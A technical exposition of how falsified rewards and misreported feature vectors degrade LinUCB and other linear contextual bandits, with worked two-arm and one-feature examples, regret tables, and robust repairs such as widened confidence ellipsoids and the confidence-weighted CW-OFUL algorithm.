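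The damage fades once the false rewards stop. Suppose the attacker stops after round 10,000. β_t keeps growing slowly and arm 1's bonus keeps shrinking, so LinUCB tries arm 2 again about 400 rounds later. The reward of 0.6 raises arm 2's score, so LinUCB tries it once more, and the score keeps rising.

### Why pushing an arm down is cheap

The attacker needed 153 false rewards to spoil 10,000 rounds, because it had to falsify a reward only when the algorithm tried arm 2, the best arm, and the false rewards made those tries rare. If the best arm's recorded reward is lower than its rival's by g, LinUCB tries the best arm at most about (β_t/g)² times. Since β_t² grows like log t, the total amount of falsification needs to grow only like log T, while the regret grows in proportion to T.

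An attacker who tells larger lies needs less corruption in total. If the attacker records a reward of 0 whenever the algorithm tries arm 2, the algorithm tries it only seven times in 10,000 rounds. The seven lies add up to 4.2, and the regret is 999. Lies smaller than the true gap between the arms achieve little. If the attacker lowers arm 2's reward by 0.05 each time, arm 2 still looks better in the record, so the algorithm keeps choosing it. The lies then add up to 475, but the regret is only 49. The corruption level alone is therefore a poor predictor of LinUCB's regret.

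Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, showed that such attacks work with far more than two arms. Their attacker sits between the users and a website, sees which item the algorithm recommends, and can change the recorded click. A seller might do this to hurt a competitor's advertising campaign. The attacker wants the algorithm to choose from a set of target arms in almost every round, whoever the user is. It leaves the rewards of those arms alone and replaces the reward of every other arm with random noise that averages zero. As long as the target arms have positive average rewards for every user, one of them will have the highest average recorded reward for each user.

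The attack works against any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T, because such an algorithm must choose the arms that look best in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The faster an algorithm learns, the fewer false rewards the attacker needs. Garcelon and colleagues found that the total falsification needed to attack a linear contextual bandit is of order log T, and tests on synthetic and real data supported their attacks.

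They also considered whether the website could detect the attack. This is hard without prior knowledge of the arms, because the replaced rewards follow a fixed distribution that fits the usual assumptions. Very low rewards are normal in advertising, where most people don't click, but they would look suspicious in some other settings. A subtler attack lowers each reward only as far as the current confidence bounds require. It is easier to detect because the false rewards change over time, so a site with older data on each arm can compare old and new averages.

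### Why inflating an arm is expensive

Raising the worse arm's rewards can cause just as much regret, but the attacker must change the rewards by a far larger total. Suppose the attacker adds 0.2 to every reward from arm 1, so that the record shows 0.7 against 0.6 for arm 2. LinUCB then chooses arm 1 about 9,850 times in 10,000 rounds, for a regret of 985. The changes total about 1,970, because the attacker must add 0.2 each time arm 1 is pulled.

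The attack fails if it stops early. If the attacker inflates only the first 150 rewards of arm 1, by a total of 30, the algorithm keeps choosing arm 1 at first, but each choice now adds an honest reward that dilutes the false ones. The algorithm returns to arm 2 after a few hundred rounds, and its regret after 10,000 rounds is about 56.

| Falsification over 10,000 rounds | Total of the lies | Regret |
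|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 |
| Arm 2 (better) lowered by 0.05 every time | 475 | 49 |
| Arm 2 lowered by 0.2 every time | 31 | 985 |
| Arm 2 recorded as 0 every time | 4.2 | 999 |
| Arm 1 (worse) raised by 0.2 in its first 150 tries | 30 | 56 |
| Arm 1 raised by 0.2 every time | 1,970 | 985 |

When the learner chooses an inflated arm, its true rewards correct the estimate unless the attacker keeps falsifying them. The learner rarely chooses an arm whose estimate has been pushed down, so the attacker has few rewards to falsify.

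Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, proved the favourable side of this for ordinary bandits. In their model each arm belongs to someone who wants it chosen as often as possible, such as a restaurant on a recommendation site that hands out discounts to get better ratings. The owner of arm i can change that arm's own rewards by at most B_i in total. If UCB runs for T rounds, it chooses an inferior arm with gap Δ_i at most

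max{3B_i/Δ_i, 81σ² ln T/Δ_i²} + 3

times in expectation, where σ is the noise scale. Each such choice adds Δ_i to the regret, so the arm contributes at most about 3B_i once B_i is large. With the numbers of the two-arm case, σ = 0.1 and a budget of 30, the bound is 903 choices, or a regret of about 90.

They also found that an owner who faces UCB does best to spend the whole budget on the first pull, whatever the other owners do. A false reward added early stays in the average for the rest of the run, so waiting gains nothing. This strategy leads to regret of order max{B, K ln T}, where B is the sum of the budgets. The upper bound is therefore tight up to constants even when every owner acts in its own interest. ε-greedy and Thompson sampling have upper bounds of the same order.

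The proof depends on nobody lowering the rewards of the best arm. The bound still holds if owners of inferior arms lower their own rewards or if the best arm's rewards go up. Feng and colleagues contrast this with unrestricted attacks, where a budget of order ln T can force UCB and ε-greedy into regret proportional to T. Their assumption fits a site where each seller can influence only its own ratings, but not one where a seller can also arrange bad ratings for a competitor.

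It is also less safe in a linear bandit than in an ordinary one. Because the arms share features, inflating one arm's rewards can change the estimate for another, which cannot happen when each arm has its own average. In the example with the third arm, raising arm 1's rewards lowered the estimate for arm 2 by 0.17. An owner who can change only its own rewards may therefore still lower a competitor's estimate.

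### Arms that keep part of the reward

An arm can also withhold some or all of its reward. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies arms that receive a private reward when chosen and decide how much to pass on, as a contractor does when setting the discount for a regular customer. The recorded reward is what the learner actually receives, but the learner can infer little from it about what the arm could have delivered.

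Suppose one arm earns 1 whenever it is chosen and another earns 0.8. If they compete, the first can pass on slightly more than 0.8 to the learner, get chosen almost always, and keep about 0.2 per round. If both pass on nothing, the learner receives the same reward from each and chooses each about half the time. The first then keeps about 0.5 per round on average and the second 0.4, so both do better than under competition. Braverman and colleagues proved that this kind of collusion can be stable. For any algorithm with low regret against arbitrarily changing rewards, there are cases where the arms have an approximate Nash equilibrium, meaning that no arm can gain much by changing only its own strategy, and the learner's total revenue in that equilibrium grows more slowly than T.

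Low regret doesn't prevent this, because regret compares the algorithm with always choosing one arm, and an arm that is always chosen has no reason to pass on any reward. The result shows that a bad equilibrium exists, but not whether the same algorithms also have good ones. It also doesn't cover LinUCB directly, since LinUCB's guarantee assumes a fixed θ* rather than arbitrary rewards.

### When a few early lies outlast honest data

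In the two-arm case, LinUCB recovers quickly once the false rewards stop, because a new reward from arm 2 carries as much information as an old one. When feature vectors change in length, old rewards can carry far more information than new ones. Wei and colleagues give an example with a single feature, true parameter θ* = 1 and no noise. In the first rounds the arms are 1 and −1, and the attacker records rewards as if the parameter were −1. After that, all rewards are recorded correctly, but the arms are ε and −ε for some small ε.

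When 100 of the 10,000 rounds are false and ε = 0.1, the false rounds add 100 to the design matrix, and the 9,900 honest rounds add ε² = 0.01 each, or 99 in total. The 99 is not quite enough to change the sign of the estimate, so the algorithm chooses the wrong arm to the end, and its regret is about 2,180. In general, the regret is of order √(CT). Widening the ellipsoid doesn't help in this example, because the two arms always have the same bonus and only the sign of the estimate decides between them.

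### Steady errors without an attacker

A steady bias can also arise when nobody lies, because average rewards are rarely an exact linear function of the features. The gap between an arm's average reward and its linear approximation acts like a corruption that recurs whenever the algorithm chooses that arm. If the gap is at most ε per round, the total over T rounds can reach Tε.

Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, proved that any algorithm with the optimal order of regret on linear problems must have regret proportional to T on some problem where a single arm departs from linearity. Their proof uses a linear problem with about √T arms. An algorithm with regret of order √T chooses inferior arms so rarely that it tries at least one of them only a handful of times. If that arm's reward is raised until it is the best arm, the algorithm will usually not detect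 the change.

Their second result concerns OFUL with two arms, whose single features are 1 and 2. Suppose the average rewards are −1 and −0.5, so the second arm is better. Data from either arm make the estimated weight negative, so the model predicts a lower reward for the second arm. Once the bonus is small, OFUL chooses the first arm in every round and earns 0.5 less on average than it would from the second. Trying the second arm again wouldn't correct the mistake, because no single weight fits both average rewards.

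Small departures can be harmless. Ghosh and colleagues cite a result that OFUL keeps its usual order of regret when the deviation is small enough relative to the differences between arms. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) proves a similar result for LinUCB on problems inside a "robust region", where the fitted values may be badly wrong but the best arm still ranks first. The lies of 0.05 in the two-arm case were harmless in the same way. But small departures can do harm when the set of arms changes over time. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) gives an example of this in which unmodified LinUCB performs poorly even though every reward is within a small ε of the linear prediction.

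### The cost nobody can avoid

No algorithm can avoid all the harm from false rewards. Suppose there are d separate arms, one worth 1 and the others worth 0, and an attacker who can change rewards by a total of C hides the good arm by recording 0 for its first C rewards. The algorithm cannot rule out an arm until it has tried it more than C times. On average it must do this for about half the arms before it finds the good one, which gives a regret of about dC/2. He and colleagues cite a proof by Bogunovic and colleagues (2021) of a lower bound of order dC, which holds even if the algorithm knows C.

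Together with the regret from ordinary learning, this makes d√T + dC the best rate to hope for when the set of arms is large. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) describes the standard benchmark for robust algorithms as a corruption term that is added to the usual regret rather than multiplying it. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) reaches the same dC term, up to logarithmic factors, even when an opponent also changes the true reward weights from round to round.

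LinUCB's regret is far above this benchmark. With d = 2, the total corruption C was about 31 after 10,000 rounds, so dC was about 61, and LinUCB's regret was 985. After a million rounds, C was 42 and dC was 84, but the regret was almost 100,000.

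## What do false feature vectors do to the bounds?

A restaurant on a food delivery platform can misdescribe its menu so that it ranks higher in more searches. The false description changes the algorithm's input, but customers still rate the meal they get. *COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a linear bandit in which each arm belongs to a seller who wants the algorithm to choose it as often as possible. In this model, the feature vectors may be false, but the rewards are not manipulated.

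LinUCB estimates θ* from the feature vectors of past choices and ranks the arms now on offer by their current vectors. A false vector distorts both the estimate and the ranking. A false reward has the same effect on the estimate, but it doesn't change the vectors used for ranking.

### How a false feature acts like a false reward

Let x_s be the feature vector that the algorithm received for the arm it chose in round s, and let x*_s be that arm's true vector. (In the definition of regret, the asterisk on x marked the best arm. Here it marks the truth.) The reward depends on the true vector, so

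r_s = θ*ᵀx*_s + η_s = θ*ᵀx_s + η_s + c_s, where c_s = θ*ᵀ(x*_s − x_s).

The last expression is the reward equation for a bandit with honest features x_s and rewards falsified by c_s. It holds for any false feature vectors, because deriving it only requires adding and subtracting θ*ᵀx_s. LinUCB also builds V_t from the reported vectors, so the bias formula for false rewards still applies, and the estimated reward of an arm x shifts by Σ (xᵀV_t⁻¹x_s)c_s.

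The noise part of the ellipsoid still holds when the feature vectors are false. Its proof requires the algorithm's vector x_s to be fixed before the noise η_s occurs, but it doesn't require x_s to be true.

Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2021) split the estimation error this way in *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* to analyse attackers who change features. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |c_s| is at most S times the length of x*_s − x_s, so small feature errors can only act like small false rewards.

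If a seller exaggerates, the arm earns less than its description promises and c_s is negative. Verma and colleagues state this case as a lemma. They compare the actual ridge estimate with the estimate that would have resulted if each reported vector had earned its full reward, θ*ᵀx_s plus the same noise. The two differ by

−V_t⁻¹ Σ g_s x_s, with g_s = θ*ᵀ(x_s − x*_s) ≥ 0,

where g_s is the amount of the over-report, or −c_s. Verma and colleagues word the lemma as a claim that over-reporting increases the bias of every estimator that uses the false features. The formula supports something weaker. It adds a term to the error, and that term can push the estimate for a particular arm down or up.

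### What the ranking adds

The comparison with false rewards explains what happens to the estimate, but not all of the regret. For each arm, let g be the amount by which its description overstates its average reward. The regret in a round is then

(described reward of the best arm − described reward of the chosen arm) + g of the chosen arm − g of the best arm,

where the described reward is θ*ᵀx for the reported vector x. A good estimate of θ* can make the part in brackets small, or even negative, but it can't remove the other two terms. Over a whole run they add up to at most S·C̃, where C̃ is the total length of the feature errors, summed over all arms and rounds.

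False features can cause regret even for a learner that knows θ*, because it will choose the wrong arm whenever the reported features make a worse arm look best. The same learner would have no regret under false rewards, because it could ignore them.

### An example with one feature

Suppose there is a single feature and θ* = 1, so an arm's average reward equals its true feature. Arm A's true and reported features are both 0.5. Arm B's true feature is 0.4, but its reported feature is 0.8. As in the two-arm case, R = 0.1, λ = 1, S = 1 and δ = 0.05. As in earlier calculations, every reward equals its mean.

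With one positive feature x, the score is x(θ̂_t + β_t/√V_t). The factor in brackets is the upper end of the confidence interval for θ* and is the same for both arms. As long as it is positive, the arm with the larger reported feature has the higher score, so LinUCB chooses B in every round and loses 0.1 each time.

After n choices of B, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.4n/(1 + 0.64n), which tends to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

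| Rounds | Estimate of θ* | Upper end of the interval | Upper bound for A (true reward 0.5) | Upper bound for B (true reward 0.4) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.245 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.397 | 0.976 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.492 | 0.656 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.517 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 1,000 |

After six rounds the interval no longer contains θ*, and A's upper bound stays below its true reward. A's estimated reward tends to 0.25, half its true reward.

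After 100 rounds, LinUCB predicts 0.394 for B and observes 0.4, so nothing in B's record looks wrong. The prediction is nearly correct because B's reported feature is twice its true value, which makes the estimated weight half its true value. LinUCB multiplies A's correctly reported feature by the same halved weight, so it underestimates A's reward.

The same log, with reported features of 0.5 and 0.8 and a steady reward of 0.4 from B, could come from three different situations.

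| Situation | θ* | True reward of A | True reward of B | Regret per round from choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B reports 0.8 instead of 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B's feature is 0.8, and someone lowers each of its rewards by 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Everything is true | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 |

In the first two rows, c_s is −0.4 in every round and the estimates are identical. The regret differs only because the true ranking of the arms differs. In the false-reward case, B is the better arm, so LinUCB chooses correctly despite a badly wrong estimate.

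More data from A would reveal the misreporting, but LinUCB would not correct its ranking. If it had to try both arms equally often, the estimate would tend to (0.25 + 0.32)/(0.25 + 0.64) ≈ 0.64. It would then predict 0.32 for A, which earns 0.5, and 0.51 for B, which earns 0.4. Both predictions would be clearly wrong, but B would still rank first because a single positive weight always favours the arm with the larger feature.

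Verma and colleagues give an instance with the same structure. The true features are 1/2 and 1/4, θ* is 1, and the second seller reports 1. LinUCB always chooses the second arm, so the estimate of θ* tends to 1/4 and the regret is 1/4 per round. The second arm's upper bound also tends to 1/4, which is what the arm earns, although a genuine feature of 1 would earn 1. The first arm's bound falls to 1/8, below its true reward of 1/2. With honest reports, LinUCB would choose the second arm only on the order of √T times, ignoring logarithms, so the seller gains almost all of the T rounds by lying.

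### When exaggeration pays

The lie works because A and B depend on the same weight. It would have no effect in the long run in the two-arm case, where arm 1 is (1,0) and arm 2 is (0,1). If arm 1 always reports (1.5,0), the estimate of the first weight tends to 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.33, and the prediction for arm 1 tends to 1.5 × 0.33 = 0.5, its true average. Arm 2 doesn't use the first weight, so the error doesn't affect its prediction.

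A seller can gain by hiding changes in quality even if no other seller's feature vector points in the same direction. In another example from Verma and colleagues, θ* = (1,1), the first arm is always (1/4,0), and the second is (0,v), where v is a new random number between 0 and 1 in each round. The second seller always reports (0,1). LinUCB learns the correct average reward for that report, 1/2, so it picks the second arm in nearly every round, including the quarter of rounds in which v is below 1/4 and the first arm is better. The regret averages 1/32 per round.

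If the arms do share directions, a false report can stop LinUCB from ever choosing an arm. Suppose that arm A's reported vector is a combination Σ a_i x_i of the other arms' reported vectors, with nonnegative weights a_i that add up to less than 1. An arm's upper confidence bound is the highest value of xᵀθ over the ellipsoid, and the highest value of a sum is at most the sum of the highest values. A's bound is therefore at most Σ a_i times the highest bound among the other arms, so LinUCB never chooses A when that highest bound is positive. In the one-feature example, A's 0.5 is 0.625 times B's falsely reported 0.8, so LinUCB never chooses A, even in the first round.

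Li and Zhong (2026) prove in *MESHA* that the same condition causes a different kind of algorithm to fail, one that names the best arm after a fixed number of trials. The algorithm divides the trials according to a G-optimal design, which minimizes the greatest uncertainty about any arm. They show that some G-optimal design gives no trials to an arm whose vector is such a combination.

In Li and Zhong's example, θ* = (1,0,0), and the true vectors are (0.5,0,0) for the first arm and (0.45,0,0) for the other two. The reported vectors are (0,1/2,1/6), (0,0.9,0) and (0,0,0.9), so the only feature that affects the reward is zero in every report. The first report is 5/9 of the second plus 5/27 of the third, and these weights sum to 20/27. The algorithm samples only the two inferior arms and fits their rewards perfectly with the parameter (0,0.5,0.5). Li and Zhong give 0.4 as the resulting estimate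 for the first arm, but it should be 1/3. Both values are below 0.45, so the algorithm discards the best arm.

By the argument about scores, LinUCB would never choose the first arm either, and would lose 0.05 per round. However, this attack works only if the best arm itself misreports its features. If the first arm reported (0.5,0,0), it would be the only arm with a nonzero first feature, so LinUCB would have no data on that direction and would try that arm.

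### Two arms with one description

When one arm copies another's reported feature vector, the estimate mixes the two arms' rewards. Li and Zhong give an example with θ* = (1,0) and true vectors (0.9,0) and (0.1,0), where both arms report (1,0) and the noise is uniform between −0.05 and 0.05. A G-optimal design splits the trials evenly, so the least-squares estimate of the first weight tends to (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. Both arms then have the same estimated reward, and the algorithm picks the worse one with probability close to 1/2.

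Here c_s is −0.1 for the better arm and −0.9 for the worse one. The shared estimate settles at 1 minus the average of the two over-reports, or 0.5, which is 0.4 too low for the better arm and 0.4 too high for the worse one.

LinUCB would give the two arms identical scores in every round. If it broke ties at random, it would lose 0.4 per round on average. The log would contain strong evidence against the reports, since the noise is tiny and one arm earns nine times as much as the other. But LinUCB keeps only V_t and the sum of r_s x_s, which don't record which arm produced which reward. Averaging each arm's rewards separately would distinguish the two after one try each.

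In the two-arm case, arm 1 could do the same by reporting (0,1), arm 2's vector. Random tie-breaking would then give a regret of about 500 after 10,000 rounds, compared with 15 when both reports are true. Arm 1 could gain more by reporting (0,1.25), which recreates the one-feature example, and the algorithm would then choose it every round.

### When other arms' bounds become too high

An over-report in round s shifts the estimate for another arm x by −(xᵀV_t⁻¹x_s)g_s. This lowers the estimate if xᵀV_t⁻¹x_s is positive, as in the one-feature example, and raises it if the product is negative. Verma and colleagues point out that the product can be negative even if every feature is nonnegative, because V_t⁻¹ can have negative off-diagonal entries.

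Suppose, as before, that the algorithm has tried arm 1, (1,0), and arm 3, (0.8,0.6), ten times each and has never tried arm 2, (0,1). This time the rewards are accurate, but arm 1 reports (1,0) when its true vector is (0.6,0). With θ* = (0.5,0.6), it earns 0.3 instead of the 0.5 its reported vector implies, so c_s = −0.2 in each of its ten rounds. The shifts are the same as those from the earlier false rewards, with the signs reversed. Arm 1's exaggeration therefore lowers its own estimate by 0.16 and arm 3's by 0.03, and raises arm 2's by 0.17.

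Under-reporting has the opposite effects. An arm that earns more than its reported features predict raises the estimates of arms that resemble it. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a seller gains by over-reporting in some rounds and under-reporting in others. Again θ* = 1. Arm 1's true feature alternates between 0 and 1, but it always reports 1/2, while arm 2's true feature is always 1/4. LinUCB chooses arm 1 every time and loses 1/4 in each round where arm 1's true feature is 0.

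In this case c_s alternates between −1/2 and +1/2, so the misreports cancel and the estimate tends to the true value of 1. All of the regret, 1/8 per round on average, comes from the ranking. If arm 1's true feature were instead 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, and rewards were 0 or 1, the log would have the same distribution as an honest one in which the feature really is 1/2 in every round, so no algorithm could tell them apart. Kleine Buening and colleagues make this argument for the alternating case, but there arm 1's rewards would be 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, a pattern that an algorithm could notice.

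As with false rewards, LinUCB usually corrects an upper bound that is too high by trying the arm. This correction fails in Li and Zhong's example with identical descriptions, because the rival's rewards keep entering the same estimate. Algorithms that expel arms for earning less than predicted may also mistake an overvalued honest arm for one that misreported.

### Lies at right angles to θ*

Some false vectors leave the described reward unchanged. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider an arm that alters its features orthogonally to θ*, so that θ*ᵀx_s = θ*ᵀx*_s although x_s and x*_s differ. They write that the estimate of θ* then becomes biased and "could be arbitrarily far off the true parameter".

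This is inconsistent with the reward equation. Here c_s = 0, so each reward fits its reported vector just as it would if the report were true. The ellipsoid therefore contains θ* in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the estimate is within Euclidean distance β_t/√λ of θ*, because every eigenvalue of V_t is at least λ. The same argument applies to the separate estimates that Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm keeps for each arm. The over-report g is also zero, so the ranking adds no regret, and the usual guarantee holds for reported vectors of length at most L.

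Lies orthogonal to θ* can still move the estimate away from θ*. Take θ* = (1,0) and an arm with true vector (0.5,0) that reports (0.5,0.5). If LinUCB chooses only this arm, the estimate tends to (0.5,0.5), whereas with honest reports it would tend to (1,0). The error arises because the penalty favors the shortest parameter that fits the data. It is orthogonal to the reported vector, so the ellipsoid stays wide in that direction. For an honest arm with vector (0,0.4), the estimated reward would be 0.2, but the bonus would be larger than 0.28, so the interval would still contain the true value, 0.

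A seller could get chosen some extra times by reporting false feature vectors, since a vector that points in a new direction has a large bonus. The elliptical potential lemma limits how long this can continue, because it holds for any sequence of reported vectors.

The seller must know θ* to keep c_s at exactly zero. If a slight misjudgement makes the described reward 0.01 too high in every round, the error in the norm of V_t grows like 0.01√n for vectors of length 1, as with any steady false reward. With the settings of the one-feature example, the error exceeds β_t after about 20,000 choices.

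### Errors that nobody intended

Features can also be wrong because of faulty measurement, guesswork or missing data. Random errors in the rewards do little harm, because they have mean zero given the past and so act as extra noise. Random errors in the features don't average out, because an error that makes x_s too large also makes c_s negative, so the products c_s x_s in the bias formula tend to have the same sign. This shrinks the estimate, an effect statisticians call attenuation.

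In the one-feature example with two honest arms, the true features are 0.5 and 0.4. In each round, the recording process adds or subtracts 0.1 with equal probability, independently for each arm. LinUCB picks the worse arm when the better one is recorded as 0.4 and the worse one as 0.5, which happens in a quarter of rounds. Its regret is therefore about 250 after 10,000 rounds. A learner that knew θ* = 1 and ranked the arms by their recorded features would do no better.

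The estimate converges to about 0.885 instead of 1, and the interval no longer contains θ* after roughly 400 rounds. The algorithm contributes to this because it tends to choose arms whose errors make them look better than they are.

Trella, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Stationary Latent Auto-Regressive Bandits*, describe a setting in which the algorithm has to fill in some features itself. One motivating example is a digital health programme whose users' engagement changes over time for reasons that scientists don't yet understand. They model the unknown cause as a hidden state that affects the rewards and depends on its own last k values. They show that the average reward is a linear function of the last k rewards and the noise in those rewards. The algorithm observes the rewards but not the noise, so the noise values are the features it has to fill in.

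Leaving the past noise in the noise term would make that term correlated across rounds, a problem that Abélès and colleagues handled by ignoring the most recent rewards. Trella and colleagues instead treat the past noise as part of the feature vector and replace it with estimates. The estimation errors then become feature errors, which they allow for by enlarging the ellipsoid. If k is known, the regret is of order k√T up to logarithmic factors, measured against a player who knows θ* and the past noise but not the hidden state.

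The enlarged ellipsoid requires a known, constant limit on the total feature error, so the error per round must shrink towards zero as T grows. It wouldn't work for the recording process above, which keeps making errors of the same size.

### The known regret

The main guarantee for false features comes from Ding and colleagues. Their attacker changes the feature vectors before the algorithm sees them, and C̃ is the total length of those changes over all arms and rounds. If the algorithm knows a limit on C̃ that is not much larger than C̃ itself, and enlarges its bonuses to match, its regret is at most of order

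d·(1 + C̃)·√T,

ignoring logarithms. Their bound for features equals their bound for false rewards plus C̃, which is the cost of ranking false descriptions.

The guarantee is useful only for very small errors. In the one-feature example, C̃ grows by 0.4 per round, so after 10,000 rounds it is 4,000 and C̃√T is 400,000, while the actual regret is 1,000. The term d·C̃·√T is below T only when C̃ is below √T/d. With 10 features, 20 arms and a million rounds, the sizes in Ding and colleagues' experiments, that limit is 100, or an average error of 0.000005 per arm and round. Their experiments used a budget of 100, but both attacks they describe change rewards, so the experiments don't test the guarantee for features.

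The equivalence with false rewards gives a better rate. Suppose an algorithm reaches the best order of regret under false rewards, d√T + dC, even when the falsification depends on the chosen arm. If it runs on the reported vectors, the corruption level C is at most S·C̃, so its regret on the described rewards is of order d√T + d·S·C̃. The ranking adds at most S·C̃ to the true regret, which doesn't change the order. With S = 1 and the sizes above, the bound is about 11,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with a million for d·C̃·√T.

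## Can the bounds be repaired when the total falsehood is limited?

False feature vectors affect the estimate like false rewards do, so a repair for false rewards also covers most of the harm from false features. The repairs below assume that the algorithm has a valid upper limit on the corruption level C. They don't try to identify which rewards are false.

### Widening the ellipsoid

The direct repair is to leave LinUCB alone and use a larger ellipsoid. False rewards add at most C·L/√λ to the error of the estimate in the norm of V_t, so with the radius

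β_t + C·L/√λ

the ellipsoid again contains θ* in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. Zhao and colleagues proved a guarantee for a version of this method that also takes the noise variance into account.

Widening the radius increases the regret bound because the proof multiplies the radius by the sum of the chosen arms' norms. That sum can be of order √(dT), so the added width contributes a regret term of order C√(dT), ignoring logarithms. The bound of Zhao and colleagues has the slightly larger order Cd√T. In both bounds, the corruption C multiplies √T instead of adding to it, so the guarantee becomes useless once C reaches about √T.

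The two-arm case shows why the wider bonus is larger than necessary. If every lie concerns one arm that the algorithm has tried n times, the lies shift that arm's estimate by at most C/(n + 1), but the wider bonus allows for a shift of C/√(n + 1). With C = 30 and n = 1,000, the bonus allows for a shift of 0.95 when the lies can cause one of at most 0.03.

### Weighting by confidence

CW-OFUL (confidence-weighted OFUL), the algorithm of He and colleagues, removes the product. A false reward moves the estimate most when the algorithm has little data on the arm that produced it, so CW-OFUL gives less weight to all rewards from such arms. Each round has three steps.

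1. Choose the arm with the highest score xᵀθ̂_t + β‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹}, as LinUCB does.
2. Give the round the weight ω_t = min(1, α/‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}), where α is a threshold fixed in advance.
3. Add ω_t x_t x_tᵀ to the design matrix, and compute the weighted ridge estimate θ̂_{t+1} = V_{t+1}⁻¹ Σ ω_s r_s x_s.

The weight depends on the feature vectors, not the reward, so an unusual reward counts as much as any other from the same arm. With a very large α, every weight is 1 and the algorithm is OFUL.

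The corruption now contributes Σ ω_s c_s x_s to the error. By the triangle inequality, its length in the norm of V_t⁻¹ is at most Σ |c_s| ω_s‖x_s‖_{V_t⁻¹}. The norm of x_s can only fall after round s, and the definition of the weight keeps ω_s‖x_s‖_{V_s⁻¹} at or below α. So the whole term is at most αC, whichever rounds the attacker picks. The noise needs no new argument. The algorithm fixes ω_s before the noise η_s occurs, so the self-normalised bound applies to the shrunken vectors √ω_s·x_s with the noise √ω_s·η_s, which is still R-sub-Gaussian. The radius is

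β = R√(d log((1 + TL²/λ)/δ)) + √λ·S + αC.

A small α shrinks the last term, but it also slows learning because V_t grows more slowly and the bonuses stay large for longer. He et al. bound the sum of the bonuses by splitting the rounds into two groups.

In rounds with weight 1, V_t is at least as large as the matrix built from those rounds alone, so the ordinary elliptical potential lemma applies and these norms sum to at most √(2Td log(1 + TL²/λ)).

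In rounds with a weight below 1, ω_t equals α/‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}, so ‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹} = ω_t‖x_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹}/α. The numerator is the squared norm of √ω_t·x_t, the vector that enters the design matrix. By the potential lemma, these squared norms sum to at most about 2d log(1 + TL²/λ), with no factor of √T. The norms ‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹} in these rounds therefore sum to at most about (2d/α) log(1 + TL²/λ).

If average rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β is at least 1, the total regret is at most

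2β√(2Td log(1 + TL²/λ)) + (2 + 2β/α)·2d log(1 + TL²/λ).

He et al. set α = (R√d + √λ·S)/C. Then αC is at most a constant times the sum of the other two parts of the radius, and β/α is C times a logarithmic factor. With λ = R²/S², the regret is of order d√T + dC, ignoring logarithms. The corruption term no longer grows with √T, so the regret per round goes to zero as long as C grows more slowly than T. If the best arm always beats the others by at least Δ, the order improves to d²/Δ + dC.

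### The two repairs on the corrupted two-arm case

In one example, an attacker with a total limit of 30 lowers the first 150 rewards of arm 2, the better arm, by 0.2 each. All other rewards equal their means. Over 10,000 rounds, widening gives a radius of about 31.5, while weighting gives α ≈ 0.038 and a radius of about 2.6.

The two radii belong to different matrices, so the gain from weighting is smaller than the ratio of the radii. Under CW-OFUL, the first reward from each arm has a weight of 0.038, and an arm's weight reaches 1 after about 1,330 tries. After 1,000 tries of an arm, its bonus is 0.13 with weighting and 1.0 with widening.

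| Algorithm | Regret after 10,000 honest rounds | Regret after 10,000 rounds with the attack | Regret after 1,000,000 rounds with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, no repair | 15 | 900 | 900 |
| Widened ellipsoid | 390 | 400 | 5,700 |
| CW-OFUL | 100 | 100 | 130 |

LinUCB's regret stops growing at 900 because the attacker reaches the limit on total falsehood. Around round 9,100, LinUCB tries arm 2 again, gets a truthfully reported reward, and never goes back to arm 1. In the long run, LinUCB does worse with the widened ellipsoid than with no repair, since it has to try arm 1 about 57,000 times before the arm's bonus is small enough to rule it out.

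CW-OFUL's regret is about 100 with or without an attack, which is the tradeoff for its protection. The table covers only one attack, aimed at LinUCB. CW-OFUL's guarantee covers every attack with a total falsehood of 30 or less, and its worst-case regret is higher than the table's figures.

### When nobody knows the corruption level

The dC term is unavoidable even for an algorithm that knows C. The problem is harder when C is unknown, and a site rarely knows how many of its clicks are fraudulent.

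He et al. replace C with a guess C̄ in the formula for α. The regret is of order d√T + dC̄ if the true corruption level C is at most C̄, but they can guarantee nothing better than regret proportional to T if C is higher. The natural guess is C̄ = √T, because the dC̄ term is then no larger than the d√T term from ordinary learning, and the regret is of order d√T for every corruption level up to √T.

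Any algorithm with the best possible regret on honest data has this cliff. The proof, which He and colleagues adapt from Bogunovic and colleagues (2021), compares two problems with d separate arms and no noise.

In the first problem, arm 1 has mean reward 1/4, every other arm has mean reward 1/8, and all rewards are reported honestly. Suppose the algorithm's expected regret on honest data is at most R_T. Each choice of an inferior arm adds 1/8 to the regret, so the algorithm chooses inferior arms at most 8R_T times on average. There are d − 1 inferior arms, so it chooses at least one of them at most 8R_T/(d − 1) times on average. By Markov's inequality, it chooses that arm fewer than 16R_T/(d − 1) times with probability at least 1/2.

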